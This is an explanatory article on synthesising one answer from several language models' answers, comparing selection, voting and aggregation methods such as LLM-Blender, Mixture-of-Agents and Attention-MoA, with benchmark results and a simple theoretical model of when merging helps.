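# Merging answers from several language models into one better answer

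## Why could one merged answer be better than every answer it was made from?

To merge answers, a program sends the same question to several language models, each of which writes a complete answer without seeing the others. One further model call then reads all the answers and writes a new one. Researchers call the models that answer first *proposers*, their answers *candidates*, and the model that reads the candidates the *aggregator*. The different models that supply candidates form the *panel*, and the aggregator can come from the panel or from outside it. One model can also supply all the candidates by answering several times, because language models choose words partly at random and so seldom write the same long answer twice.

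People merge answers because models are good at different questions. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, ran 11 open models on 5,000 instructions and ranked the answers. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21.22% of the instructions. Someone who used only Vicuna would have missed the best available answer about four times in five.

### Picking an answer and writing one

Merging is easy to confuse with other ways to use several models, which *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts by when the combining happens. Before any model answers, a *router* can send the question to the one model likely to do best. In *selection*, several models answer, then a ranker, a reward model (which predicts how much people would like an answer) or a language model acting as judge scores the candidates, and the user gets the winner unchanged. In *synthesis*,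 the technical name for merging, an aggregator writes a new answer from the candidates. Engineers can also combine the models themselves rather than their whole answers, by averaging their probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one) or by blending their weights into a single model.

*Majority vote* selects an answer without a judge. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem from one model and returned the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works here because a program can check whether two final answers are the same number. It can't count votes this way among three essays on insurance law, so voting needs a fixed set of possible answers.

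Selecting one of the candidate answers can't produce anything better than the best candidate, and an imperfect judge will often pick a worse one. Voting has the same limit, because it can't return an answer that no candidate gave. Jiang and colleagues made this point in 2023 and, after ranking the candidates, used a small model to write a new answer from the top three.

A merged answer can be better than the best candidate. If one candidate has the right dates and another has the right caveat, the aggregator can write an answer with both. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of merged answers with the candidates and found that most of the text came directly from them, while the small remainder was rephrasing and connecting words. So any gain probably comes mostly from recombining what the candidates already had. The aggregator can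 also go beyond the candidates. If they are all wrong, the instructions in *CoT-based Synthesizer* (2025) tell it to "try to generate a correct answer" itself.

A merged answer can also be worse than every answer it was made from, though people tend to mention this less. A selector with a terrible judge can do no worse than return the worst candidate, but an aggregator can drop the good parts of every candidate and add a mistake of its own.

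### How to score a long answer

Whether a merged answer is better depends on who grades it. For maths problems, researchers can simply count correct answers. For a two-page answer about the steel market in New Zealand, they mostly use one of two methods, both of which have another language model, the *model judge*, do the grading.

Under *rubric scoring*, the judge gets a list of criteria and marks the answer on each. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) use the example of a user asking how to manage mild hypertension. The criteria include suggesting changes to diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a healthcare provider and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. An answer that meets four criteria out of five scores 0.8. They argue that "does it recommend seeing a doctor?" is much easier to judge consistently than "is it good?", and that anyone can check afterwards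 which criteria an answer failed.

Some rubrics also have weights and penalties. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research questions with 3,934 criteria, 415 of which describe things an answer should not do. The judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The score is the sum of weight times mark, divided by what full marks on all the positive criteria would earn, times 100. For example, a rubric might have two positive criteria, with weights 10 and 5, and one penalty criterion with weight −10. An answer that gets 4 and 2 on the positive criteria earns 50 out of a possible 60. If it also gets 3 on the penalty criterion, it loses 30 and scores 100 × 20/60, or 33.3.

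In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one without using criteria, and the result is a win rate. Khairi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 languages. When Cohere's Command A merged five of its own answers, its win rate was above 50% in German and Spanish. A win rate depends on the opponent and doesn't show how much better the winner was. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the merged answer beat the candidate from Claude Opus 5 on 49 questions, lost on 49 and tied on 2. Against GPT-5.6 Sol it won 87 of 100, but its average lead was only 6.18 points.

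Model judges are noisy as well as biased toward long answers. Wu and colleagues had a second judge re-mark 120 answers to 30 of the questions, and the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 3.54 points on average. The judges agreed on whether the merged answer beat the aggregator working alone for 93.3% of the questions, but on whether it beat Claude for only 60%. A difference therefore has to be much larger than half a point to hold up under a different judge.

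### Better than what?

A merged answer can beat four different things, and some of these wins are more impressive than others. Wu and colleagues reported enough data to check all four. Their panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers. The aggregator, Grok 4.6, made structured notes on the three candidates and then wrote the final answer from the notes. The merged answers averaged 70.98 points.

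| Baseline | Score | Merged answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 65.99 | +4.99 |
| Best single member (Claude Opus 5) | 70.52 | +0.47 |
| Aggregator answering alone (Grok 4.6) | 50.19 | +20.79 |
| Oracle selection | 72.35 | −1.36 |

Beating the *average candidate* shows only that merging is better than picking a panel member at random. An aggregator that always copied Claude's answer would have beaten this baseline by 4.5 points.

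The *best single member* is the panel model with the highest average score when it answers alone. The comparison with this model is the one that matters to users, who could have asked it and paid for one answer instead of several. Here the merged answer leads by 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, so Wu and colleagues can't distinguish the lead from zero.

Beating the *aggregator answering alone* proves that the candidates contributed something. This check is necessary because a strong aggregator from outside a weak panel can beat every panel member while mostly ignoring their answers. Wu and colleagues' experiment has the opposite problem. Grok did badly by itself on these questions, so the merged answer's 20-point lead over it mostly reflects how much better the candidates' answers were than Grok's own.

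The evidence for merging is convincing when the merged answers beat both the best member and the aggregator on its own. Khairi and colleagues found this on a set of geography questions, where Command A merged the answers of five models, including itself. Alone, Command A was right 40.5% of the time, the lowest of the five, and the best member, DeepSeek-V3, was right 48.9% of the time. The merged answers were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for answers that a reward model picked from the same candidates.

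*Oracle selection* means using the scores to choose the best candidate for each question. It can't be deployed, because the scores don't exist when someone needs the answer, but it is the best that any selection method can do. A merged answer that beats it is therefore better than any selector could have achieved. Khairi and colleagues had Command A write five translations of each English text and then merge them, and used an automatic metric to compare the results with human reference translations. The merged translation scored above the best of the five in German, Russian and Chinese, by 0.8 points in Chinese, but not in the other seven languages.

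Wu and colleagues' merged answers outscored all three candidates on 42 of the 100 questions, but on average they fell 1.36 points short of the oracle, which takes the highest-scored candidate every time. Some of those 42 wins must be luck with the judge, but luck also helps the oracle, because some of the highest scores are too generous by mistake. The oracle scored 1.83 points higher than Claude, so a perfect selector could have added only that much to asking Claude every time. When one panel member is well ahead of the others, selection can't gain much, and most of what a merge can gain has to come from writing answers that none of the candidates contained.

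### When merging pays: a worked example

Consider a question with five requirements, each worth one point, and three candidate answers. Suppose the aggregator keeps a point 100% of the time if all three candidates include it, 80% of the time if two do, and 50% of the time if only one does. These are round numbers close to the rates that Wu and colleagues measured.

On an even panel, three candidates might meet requirements {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,5}. On a lopsided panel, they might meet {1,2,3,4}, {1,2} and {1,5}. Together, the candidates on each panel meet all five requirements.

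| Requirement | Even panel: candidates with it | Expected points | Lopsided panel: candidates with it | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Merged answer | | 3.6 | | 3.3 |
| Best candidate | | 3 | | 4 |

The merge wins by 0.6 points on the even panel and loses by 0.7 on the lopsided one, with the same aggregator and the same pool of available points in both cases.

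To see why, start from the best candidate and count what changes. The merge adds points that only the other candidates had, at whatever rate the aggregator keeps them. It loses some of the points that the best candidate had. It may also bring in errors, either copied from a weaker candidate or invented along the way. So the merged answer comes out ahead when

A merged answer can be better than every answer it was made from because the other candidates may contain good points that the best one lacks. The merged answer beats the best candidate when the points the aggregator keeps from the others outweigh the points it drops from the best candidate and the harm from any new errors it introduces.

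On the even panel, the others add requirements 4 and 5, for a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 points. The expected loss from the best candidate is 0.2 each on requirements 2 and 3, or 0.4, so the merge is worthwhile if its errors remove less than 0.6 points. On the lopsided panel, the others add only requirement 5, for a gain of 0.5. The expected loss is 0.2 on requirement 2 and 0.5 each on requirements 3 and 4, or 1.2, so the merge loses more than it gains even if it makes no errors.

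On the lopsided panel, the strongest model's best points are the ones no other model made, and this aggregator treats them as minority opinions. To break even, it would have to keep points made by only one candidate about 73% of the time, compared with 20% on the even panel. This suggests that it would be hard to improve a very strong model by adding a few weaker ones.

The conclusion depends partly on the example's assumption that the aggregator only counts how many candidates make a point. A better aggregator would give more weight to the long, careful candidate, and at the extreme it could copy that candidate whole and get a tie. Leaving out points found in only one candidate can lose good ones, but it also removes mistakes. If the best candidate contains an error and the merge leaves it out, that counts in the merge's favor.

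Individual merges vary around these averages. If each point survives or disappears independently of the rest, the merge on the even panel beats its best candidate 56% of the time and falls below it 11% of the time. On the lopsided panel, the merge still beats its best candidate about one time in ten.

Here, "best candidate" means the best answer to this question, which is the oracle's standard. Over a whole set of questions, the merged answers only have to beat those of the best single model. This is an easier target when different models give the best answer to different questions, as the 11 models of 2023 did, but hardly easier when one model is nearly always best.

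### What theory can prove about merging

The worked example assumes that the candidates differ. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, February 2026) considers a harder case, in which all the proposers are copies of the same model. It gives a mathematical answer, for a simplified setting, to whether merging their answers can still produce something that no single prompt could have got out of that model.

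In that world an answer is a list of numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, none of them negative. Each number is the amount of some characteristic the answer has, such as the share of a reading list that covers macroeconomics, or the amount of made-up material. Two things hold the designer back:

- The model has limits, which take the form of linear inequalities between the characteristics. For example, x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ could mean that the model can't produce the good stuff (x₃) without at least as much of two kinds of bad stuff.
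- The prompt is blunt. The designer can't reward the characteristics directly, only broader *features*, each of which is a weighted sum of characteristics passed through an increasing function.

The designer gives each copy of the model a reward, which must never fall when every feature rises, and a budget that caps the sum of the feature values. The copy returns the highest-scoring answer within its own limits and its budget. An answer is *elicitable* if some reward and budget would make the model return it. Merging adds power when each candidate is elicitable but the merged answer isn't.

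Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan found three ways a merged answer can be better than every answer it was made from. Their small examples all use three characteristics, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two features, x₁ + q·x₃ and x₂ + q·x₃. The characteristic x₃ contributes to both features with strength q.

*Support expansion* means that the merged answer has characteristics that a candidate lacked. Suppose q is 0.6 and the model has no limits. The designer wants half of x₁ and half of x₂, written [½, ½, 0], but no single prompt will get it. That answer scores 0.5 on both features, while the generalist answer [0, 0, 1] uses the same budget and scores 0.6 on both, so any reward the designer can write will favour the generalist. The designer can instead ask one copy for only the first feature, which yields [1, 0, 0], ask another for only the second, which yields [0, 1, 0], and average the two. This is a formal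 version of the even panel, where one candidate had requirement 4 and another had requirement 5.

*Feasibility expansion* means that merging produces an answer the model can't write itself. For example, suppose q = 2 and the model can only write answers where x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. One copy returns [1, 0, 1] and another returns [0, 1, 1], so each has the good characteristic (x₃) and a different flaw (x₁ or x₂). Keeping only what they share gives [0, 0, 1], which has no flaws but breaks the limit, so the model couldn't have written it.

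*Binding-set contraction* is the least intuitive. A limit "binds" when an answer sits right up against it. Contraction happens when the merged answer is free of a limit that was binding on a candidate. Suppose q is 0.2 and the limit is reversed to x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃, so that the bad characteristics can't appear without the good one. The model can write the pure answer, [0, 0, 1], but no prompt will get it to, because x₃ adds so little to the features that every reward pushes the model to add as much x₁ and x₂ as the limit allows. For the same budget, [¼, ¼, ½] scores 0.35 on both features, while the pure answer scores 0.2. Merging can still produce the pure answer, by keeping only what [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 1] have in common.

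According to the main theorem, merging adds power only if the merged answer is beyond the model's limits or if, compared with each candidate in turn, it has a new characteristic or has escaped a binding limit. This holds however good or bad the designer is at writing prompts.

Breaking the model's limits is always enough for merging to help, but the other two mechanisms aren't always enough. Merging [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 0] into [1, 1, 1] adds a characteristic to every candidate, yet Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that it never produces an answer that a prompt couldn't reach. Their test for what a prompt can reach explains why. An answer is out of reach when some small change to it would stay within the model's limits, use less budget and lower none of the features, since the model would always make that change. Merging helps only if such a change is possible at the merged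 answer but impossible at every candidate. The paper's exact condition also requires the candidates to rule out the change by a sufficient margin.

If a model had no limits, keeping only what the candidate answers agree on would never add power. Combining their contents still could, because the prompt would still be imprecise. On this account, filtering by agreement helps only because models have weaknesses, while pooling different material would remain useful even as models improve.

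Merging also helped in an experiment with real models, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote lists of paper titles. The designer wanted a list split between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but could ask only for "computer science theory" or "economics". Joining the lists from the two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest result from any single allowed prompt was 74% and 0%. When the designer could name the two narrow topics, one prompt produced 52% and 51% (a title can count for both topics), so a more specific prompt would have worked as well as merging. The examples for the other two mechanisms showed much smaller gaps between merged lists and the best single prompt. The pattern held in almost all of the variations tested, including newer models and panels of different models.

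This theory covers which answers merging can reach, but not whether those answers are good. It treats the model as deterministic and the model's limits as linear. It probably differs most from practice in the merging step, which it treats as an exact sum or an exact overlap. A real aggregator is another language model with its own limits, which reads several long documents and rewrites them following a prompt.

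## How does an aggregator write one answer from several?

In practice, each merge is a single model call, and designs differ mostly in what they do before that call and how often they repeat it.

Most current designs build on two systems. LLM-Blender (2023) uses small models trained for the task. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) prompts ordinary chat models, without further training, to combine the candidate answers, then repeats the step on the results.

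The scores of both are out of date, because newer models have long since surpassed the ones they used. In June 2024, six open models combined as a Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests, ahead of GPT-4o. In January 2026, *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, scored 65.94% on the same benchmark by itself. In the old results, the gap between a merged answer and the answers that went into it still matters.

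### LLM-Blender: rank the candidates, then fuse the best three

Jiang and colleagues trained two small models for LLM-Blender. PairRanker, with 400 million parameters, ranks the candidate answers. GenFuser, with 3 billion, takes the top three as input and writes the final answer.

The dataset contained 110,000 instructions from four public collections, along with answers to each from all 11 open models. Of these instructions, 100,000 were for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Each came with a reference answer, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written 93% of the references. They averaged 66 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

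PairRanker never scores a candidate in isolation. Jiang and colleagues' reasoning was that answers from decent models differ in subtle ways, and that even people struggle to grade such answers without seeing them side by side. The ranker reads the question together with two candidates, A and B, and outputs a number for each. The pair score is the difference between the two numbers:

s(A, B) = a − b

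A positive score means the ranker rates A higher, and a larger score means more confidence. In training, an automatic metric, BARTScore, measured which of the two candidates was closer to the reference answer, and the ranker learned to score that one higher.

The score can change when the two candidates swap places in the input. Jiang and colleagues therefore shuffled the order during training, and when LLM-Blender runs, the ranker reads every pair both ways round. For 11 candidates that means 110 readings. A candidate's total is the sum of the scores from readings where it came first, minus the sum from readings where it came second. Here is a made-up example with three candidates:

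| First in the input | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.8 | | −0.3 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.1 | |

A's row adds up to 1.7 and its column to −1.5, so its score is 1.7 − (−1.5) = 3.2. In the same way, C gets −0.8 and B gets −2.4, so the order is A, C, B. Another method uses fewer comparisons by keeping a current winner and comparing it with each remaining candidate in turn, which takes ten comparisons for 11 candidates. It was less accurate, and it doesn't rank the other candidates.

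GenFuser then receives the question followed by the top three candidates, with no instructions for combining them. It learned from the training examples to turn this kind of input into something like the reference answer.

To grade the results, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the answers to each test question in pairs, with the reference answer in view, and ranked the answers by their wins. Vicuna came first most often, but Open Assistant was the best model on average.

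| Answer | Average rank | At least as good as Open Assistant's |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 4.13 | 64.77% |
| Open Assistant | 3.90 | |
| PairRanker's first choice | 3.20 | 57.79% |
| GenFuser's answer from the top three | 3.01 | 77.72% |

About four fifths of LLM-Blender's improvement in average rank came from ranking the answers. Ranking alone improved on the best model by 0.70 places, and fusion added another 0.19, bringing the average rank to 3.01. The paper's introduction gives 3.2 as the full system's average rank, but in the results table that figure belongs to ranking alone. Fusion looks more valuable in the head-to-head comparison with Open Assistant, where it raised the share of answers that were at least as good by 20 percentage points.

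Some of that may be imitation. Jiang and colleagues trained GenFuser to reproduce reference answers that came mostly from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the judge was ChatGPT, which could see the references. On BERTScore, another measure of similarity to the reference, the fused answers scored 79.09, while picking the closest of the 11 candidates every time would have scored 77.67. A fuser could score that high by combining the candidates well or by learning to write like ChatGPT, and we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed. The fused answers also had an average rank of 3.01, so about two of the original candidates still beat them on a typical question.

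### Mixture-of-Agents: one prompt, several layers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, replaced the trained fuser with a prompt. Their design arranges models in layers, and they describe it with one formula:

yᵢ = ⊕ [Aᵢ,₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢ,ₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Here x₁ is the user's question, and Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th model in layer i. The symbol ⊕ means "list these answers under the synthesis prompt", and the plus sign means "attach the text that follows". In layer 1, every model answers the question independently. The program lists their answers under the prompt, attaches the original question, and sends the result to every model in layer 2. Each of those models writes its own merged answer, and these become the list for layer 3. In the last layer only one model writes, and the user gets its answer.

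The ⊕ step in the formula only assembles text. The next layer's models do the merging when they read that text, so a model in a middle layer is both an aggregator and a proposer.

The synthesis prompt is a short paragraph followed by a numbered list of candidate answers. The paragraph identifies the candidates as answers from several open-source models to the user's latest question and instructs the model to combine them into one high-quality answer. It also instructs the model to judge them critically, because some of the material may be wrong or biased. The new answer should improve on the candidates instead of repeating them, and it should be accurate, thorough and well organised.

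The prompt doesn't specify whether to give weight to agreement between candidates, what to do when two candidates contradict each other, or whether to keep a point that only one makes. How the aggregator handles these cases determines how much of the best candidate remains in the final answer.

Later papers still use the wording. *RMoA* (2025) reuses its opening sentences, and Wen and colleagues use it almost verbatim. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adapts it as a baseline, adding a line that the model may side with one answer or use the answers' reasoning to reach a better one.

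Wang and colleagues' default set-up used six open models: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. All six generated responses in each layer except the last, where Qwen1.5-110B alone wrote the final answer. With three layers, one answer takes 13 model calls.

They tested it mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each of the system's answers with one from an older GPT-4 model. The main score is the *length-controlled win rate*, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. They also used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten. The conference version (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published under the same title, added Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries.

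| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, open models only | 65.1% | 9.25 | 77.4% |
| The same, with GPT-4o as last aggregator | 65.7% | 9.40 | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5% | 9.19 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 55.0% | 9.31 | 82.0% |
| WizardLM alone | 51.3% | 8.78 | 71.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 43.9% | 8.96 | 56.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasised the 7.6-point win over GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o wasn't on the panel, though, so that comparison is about whether open models could catch a closed one. For merging, the relevant comparison is with WizardLM, the best single member on AlpacaEval, and there the lead is 13.8 points. (Without the length adjustment, WizardLM alone did slightly better than the merged answers, 62.3% to 59.8%.)

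On MT-Bench, the merged answers nearly tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They scored 9.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over three runs, compared with 9.19 for GPT-4o and 9.31 for GPT-4 Turbo. Strong models were already near the top of the scale, so there was little room to improve. On Arena-Hard, the open panel scored below GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo but above each of its members in the table.

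In experiments with Qwen1.5-110B as the last aggregator, the largest gain on AlpacaEval came from giving it a second candidate to read. Qwen scored 43.9% alone and 47.8% when it rewrote one draft of its own. With candidates from two different models it scored 58.8%, and with six it scored 61.3%. Adding another full layer raised the score to 65.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of layers, since the user sees nothing until the last one begins to write.

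Results on a set of competition maths problems showed the same pattern. Mixtral's accuracy rose from 28.2% alone to 53.4% after one merge and 55.6% after two. WizardLM, the strongest of the six models on these problems, rose from 54.4% to 57.4% and then 58.0%.

### Does the aggregator merge the candidates or pick one?

An aggregator seems to do more than find the best candidate and lightly reword it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B read the six candidates and name the best one, which they used unchanged. The chosen answers had a clearly lower win rate than the new answers the same model wrote from the same candidates.

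They also measured how much text the merged answer shared with each candidate, using BLEU, which counts runs of words that two texts have in common. For each question, they ranked the six candidates by overlap with the merged answer and by the GPT-4 judge's preference. The correlation between the two rankings was positive for the aggregators they tested but stayed below about 0.3, so the merged answers had only a weak tendency to share more text with the candidates the judge preferred. This doesn't show whether an aggregator recognised those candidates as better or would have written something similar to them anyway.

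In one of their examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". Llama's candidate explained that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, Qwen's described the mix of rock, pop and Latin music, and WizardLM's mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the Billboard chart. The merged answer included all three points, and the judge gave it a preference score of 0.99, the same as the best candidate, WizardLM's. In another example, a user asked how to become an author. No candidate scored above 0.16, but the merged answer, a longer list of steps drawn from several of them, scored 0.33.

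Later evidence on selection versus synthesis is mixed. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 42 tasks, from code review to fiction. In one condition, a panel of three judge models picked the best answer. In another, Claude Sonnet merged the three answers in a single round, as in Mixture-of-Agents. Compared with a single answer from Claude Opus, the picked answers had a win rate of 0.810 and the merged ones 0.179, where 0.5 means parity. Selection did better than merging on all 42 tasks.

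This is strong evidence against one way of merging, but the comparison was uneven. The judges who picked the winning answers also graded them. When two independent judges graded the answers instead, the gap shrank to 0.611 against 0.312, which is still large. Claude Sonnet also did the merging, while the competing answer came from Claude Opus, a stronger model. Maryanskyy and colleagues didn't test Sonnet answering alone, so part of the loss could be due to judges preferring Opus's writing to Sonnet's.

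They explain the result with a small model of selection. Let M be the average quality of the candidates, O the quality that oracle selection would reach, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. Expected quality is then

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

A mixed panel beats its best single member, whose quality is B, only when s is greater than (B − M) / (O − M). For Wu and colleagues' panel, the threshold is (70.52 − 65.99) / (72.35 − 65.99), or about 0.71, so a selector would have to capture more than about 71% of the available gain to beat the best member.

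The formula is useful for selection. Maryanskyy and colleagues also apply it to synthesis, which they treat as a selector with a skill of zero or less, arguing that it blends everything together. This assumption rules out from the start a merged answer better than the best candidate.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the opposite for AI agents that attempt a task several times, each time leaving a long record of searches and steps. On open-ended research tasks, writing a new solution from all the records beat picking the best attempt by a large margin. The paper's explanation is that the good parts are spread over several attempts, so picking one loses some of them. The gap was smaller on search tasks, where an attempt is usually plainly right or plainly wrong and picking is easy.

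### Why a good proposer can be a poor aggregator

Wang and colleagues tested each of their six models as an aggregator and as a proposer, always with a single merge. As an aggregator, each model merged one candidate from each of the six. As a proposer, each model wrote all six candidates, and Qwen1.5-110B merged them. The table also gives each model's score alone, where they reported it.

| Model | Alone | As aggregator | Change from answering alone | As proposer |
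|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | +17.4 | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | +22.7 | 53.3% |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% | +1.6 | 63.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | +17.5 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | +10.6 | 60.6% |
| DBRX | | 41.5% | | 55.1% |

WizardLM was the best model alone and the best proposer, but its score barely improved when it merged six answers. Llama 3 was the second-best proposer and the second-worst aggregator. Wang and colleagues list it among the models that are good in both roles, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 45.0% as an aggregator. Three of the six aggregators (Mixtral, Llama 3 and DBRX) wrote merged answers that scored lower than WizardLM's own. Their inputs always included a WizardLM answer, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

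Proposers and aggregators need different strengths. A proposer has to supply material that the aggregator would not have produced itself. Clumsy structure or a few mistakes in a proposer's answer do little harm, because the aggregator will rewrite the text and may leave the mistakes out. An aggregator has to read several long answers, find where they conflict, decide which is right and produce clean prose, and any weakness in that prose reaches the user directly.

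The benchmark's length adjustment probably also affects which models do well as aggregators. It lowers WizardLM's win rate by 11 points, a sign that WizardLM writes long answers. Long answers do no harm in a proposer, since they give the aggregator more to work with, but they count against an aggregator's final score. The adjustment raises the win rates of the two Qwen models and Mixtral by 9 or 10 points, and those three improved most as aggregators. Llama 3's win rate barely changes, and its improvement ranked between theirs and WizardLM's. Five models give only suggestive evidence, but some of what looks like skill at merging may be a habit of writing concisely.

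Wen and colleagues found something similar with newer models when they varied the aggregator but kept the same five models writing the drafts. The system scored 91.15% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as aggregator and 78.33% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst choice, though Gemini wasn't the weakest model when answering alone. The researchers suspect that aggregation depends on handling long inputs and resolving conflicts, but they don't test this. The length pattern holds here too. When the models answer alone, the adjustment lowers Gemini's score by 17 points and raises Claude's by 12.

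Models that do better alone also tend to produce better merged answers, especially as aggregators. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues fitted a line through the models' scores in each role. Each extra point of solo win rate was associated with 0.59 more points for the merged answer when the model was the aggregator, and 0.28 when it was the proposer. So if only one strong model is available, it is usually better used as the aggregator. But the line predicts about 60% for WizardLM as an aggregator, and its actual score was 52.9%, so the only safe way to choose an aggregator is to test it in that role.

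### Attention-MoA: models comment on each other's drafts

In a plain Mixture-of-Agents, the proposers within a layer never respond to each other's work, so the aggregator has to spot any mistake without help while reading the other answers. Earlier work let models debate, but mainly on questions with short answers. When Wang and colleagues adapted two such methods to AlpacaEval, the methods scored 53.5% and 47.6% after one round, against 61.3% for a single Mixture-of-Agents merge.

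Attention-MoA adds a round of comments before the merge. One layer works as follows:

1. Each model writes a draft.
2. Each model compares its own draft with every other model's and writes suggestions for the other's. It also reviews its own.
3. Each model collects the suggestions about its draft, decides which are reasonable, and revises.
4. An aggregator merges the revised drafts.

With five models, step 2 produces 25 sets of comments. A variant uses fewer calls by having each model comment on all the other drafts in one call. The name is an analogy with attention, the mechanism in language models that controls how much each word influences the others. Here the influence takes the form of written advice.

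From the second layer on, another call combines the new merged answer with the merged answers from all earlier layers, so that good points from early layers aren't lost. That call can also end the process if the latest layer brought no improvement.

Wen and colleagues' panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1, with Claude as the aggregator. They count a round of drafting and its merge as one layer. These are the AlpacaEval scores, with the number of tokens each system used per question:

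| System | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone (best member) | 73.49% | |
| Mixture-of-Agents, 1 layer | 84.60% | 44,000 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, 3 layers (its best) | 88.56% | 287,000 |
| Attention-MoA, 1 layer | 89.48% | 285,000 |
| Attention-MoA, 5 layers (its best) | 91.15% | 1,189,000 |

The figure for five layers already includes savings from caching, which avoids processing repeated text again. Without caching it would be higher.

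Attention-MoA beat Mixture-of-Agents by 2.59 points in its main result, but by 0.92 points when both used about the same number of tokens. That isn't much, since Wang and colleagues' repeated runs of one system had a standard deviation of 0.6. One ordinary merging layer scored 11 points higher than Claude alone, and everything after that added 6.6 points while using 27 times as many tokens. On MT-Bench, Attention-MoA scored 9.32, Mixture-of-Agents 9.13 and Claude 8.62.

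The design also worked with five small open models. The best of them, Mistral Small, scored 65.94% alone. A plain Mixture-of-Agents scored 75.07%, and Attention-MoA scored 77.36%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

To check whether the comments fix mistakes, Wen and colleagues had Claude compare Qwen-Max's first and revised drafts on all 805 questions. The revision corrected a factual or logical error in 46 cases (5.7%) and improved the answer in some other way in 107 (13.3%). The other 652 count as no improvement, and the tally doesn't show how many revisions made a draft worse. General improvements may outnumber corrections because each model is prompted to consider whether parts of its own answer could help the other model, which encourages sharing material more than looking for errors.

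A chess problem that required checkmate in one move is a good example of the error-hunting. The plain Mixture-of-Agents recommended a queen move that sounded plausible but was illegal. Attention-MoA rejected the same move because a bishop blocked the queen's path, and it found the right one.

### ReM-MoA: a memory of earlier reasoning

Adding layers to a plain Mixture-of-Agents eventually makes it worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment the decline was small, from 88.56% at three layers to 87.89% at five. *ReM-MoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline with small models and attributes it to three causes. First, each layer passes on its errors along with its good ideas. Second, a layer receives only the previous layer's answers, so strong reasoning is lost if the next layer doesn't repeat it. Third, all the models in a layer are given the same text, so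 their reasoning becomes more similar.

*RMoA* had already addressed some of this in 2025. It passes on only a varied subset of the answers, with a note of what changed since the previous layer. Its aggregator looks for common points and discrepancies, writes a draft, and then adds the insights or corrections that only some answers contain. But *RMoA* still draws on only the previous layer.

ReM-MoA keeps a record of every attempt at the question. After each layer, a reviewer model reads all the new attempts together, scores each from 1 to 10 and explains the score in a sentence or two. The program adds the scores and explanations to the record and never removes anything. Before the next layer, it picks a different selection from the record for each model.

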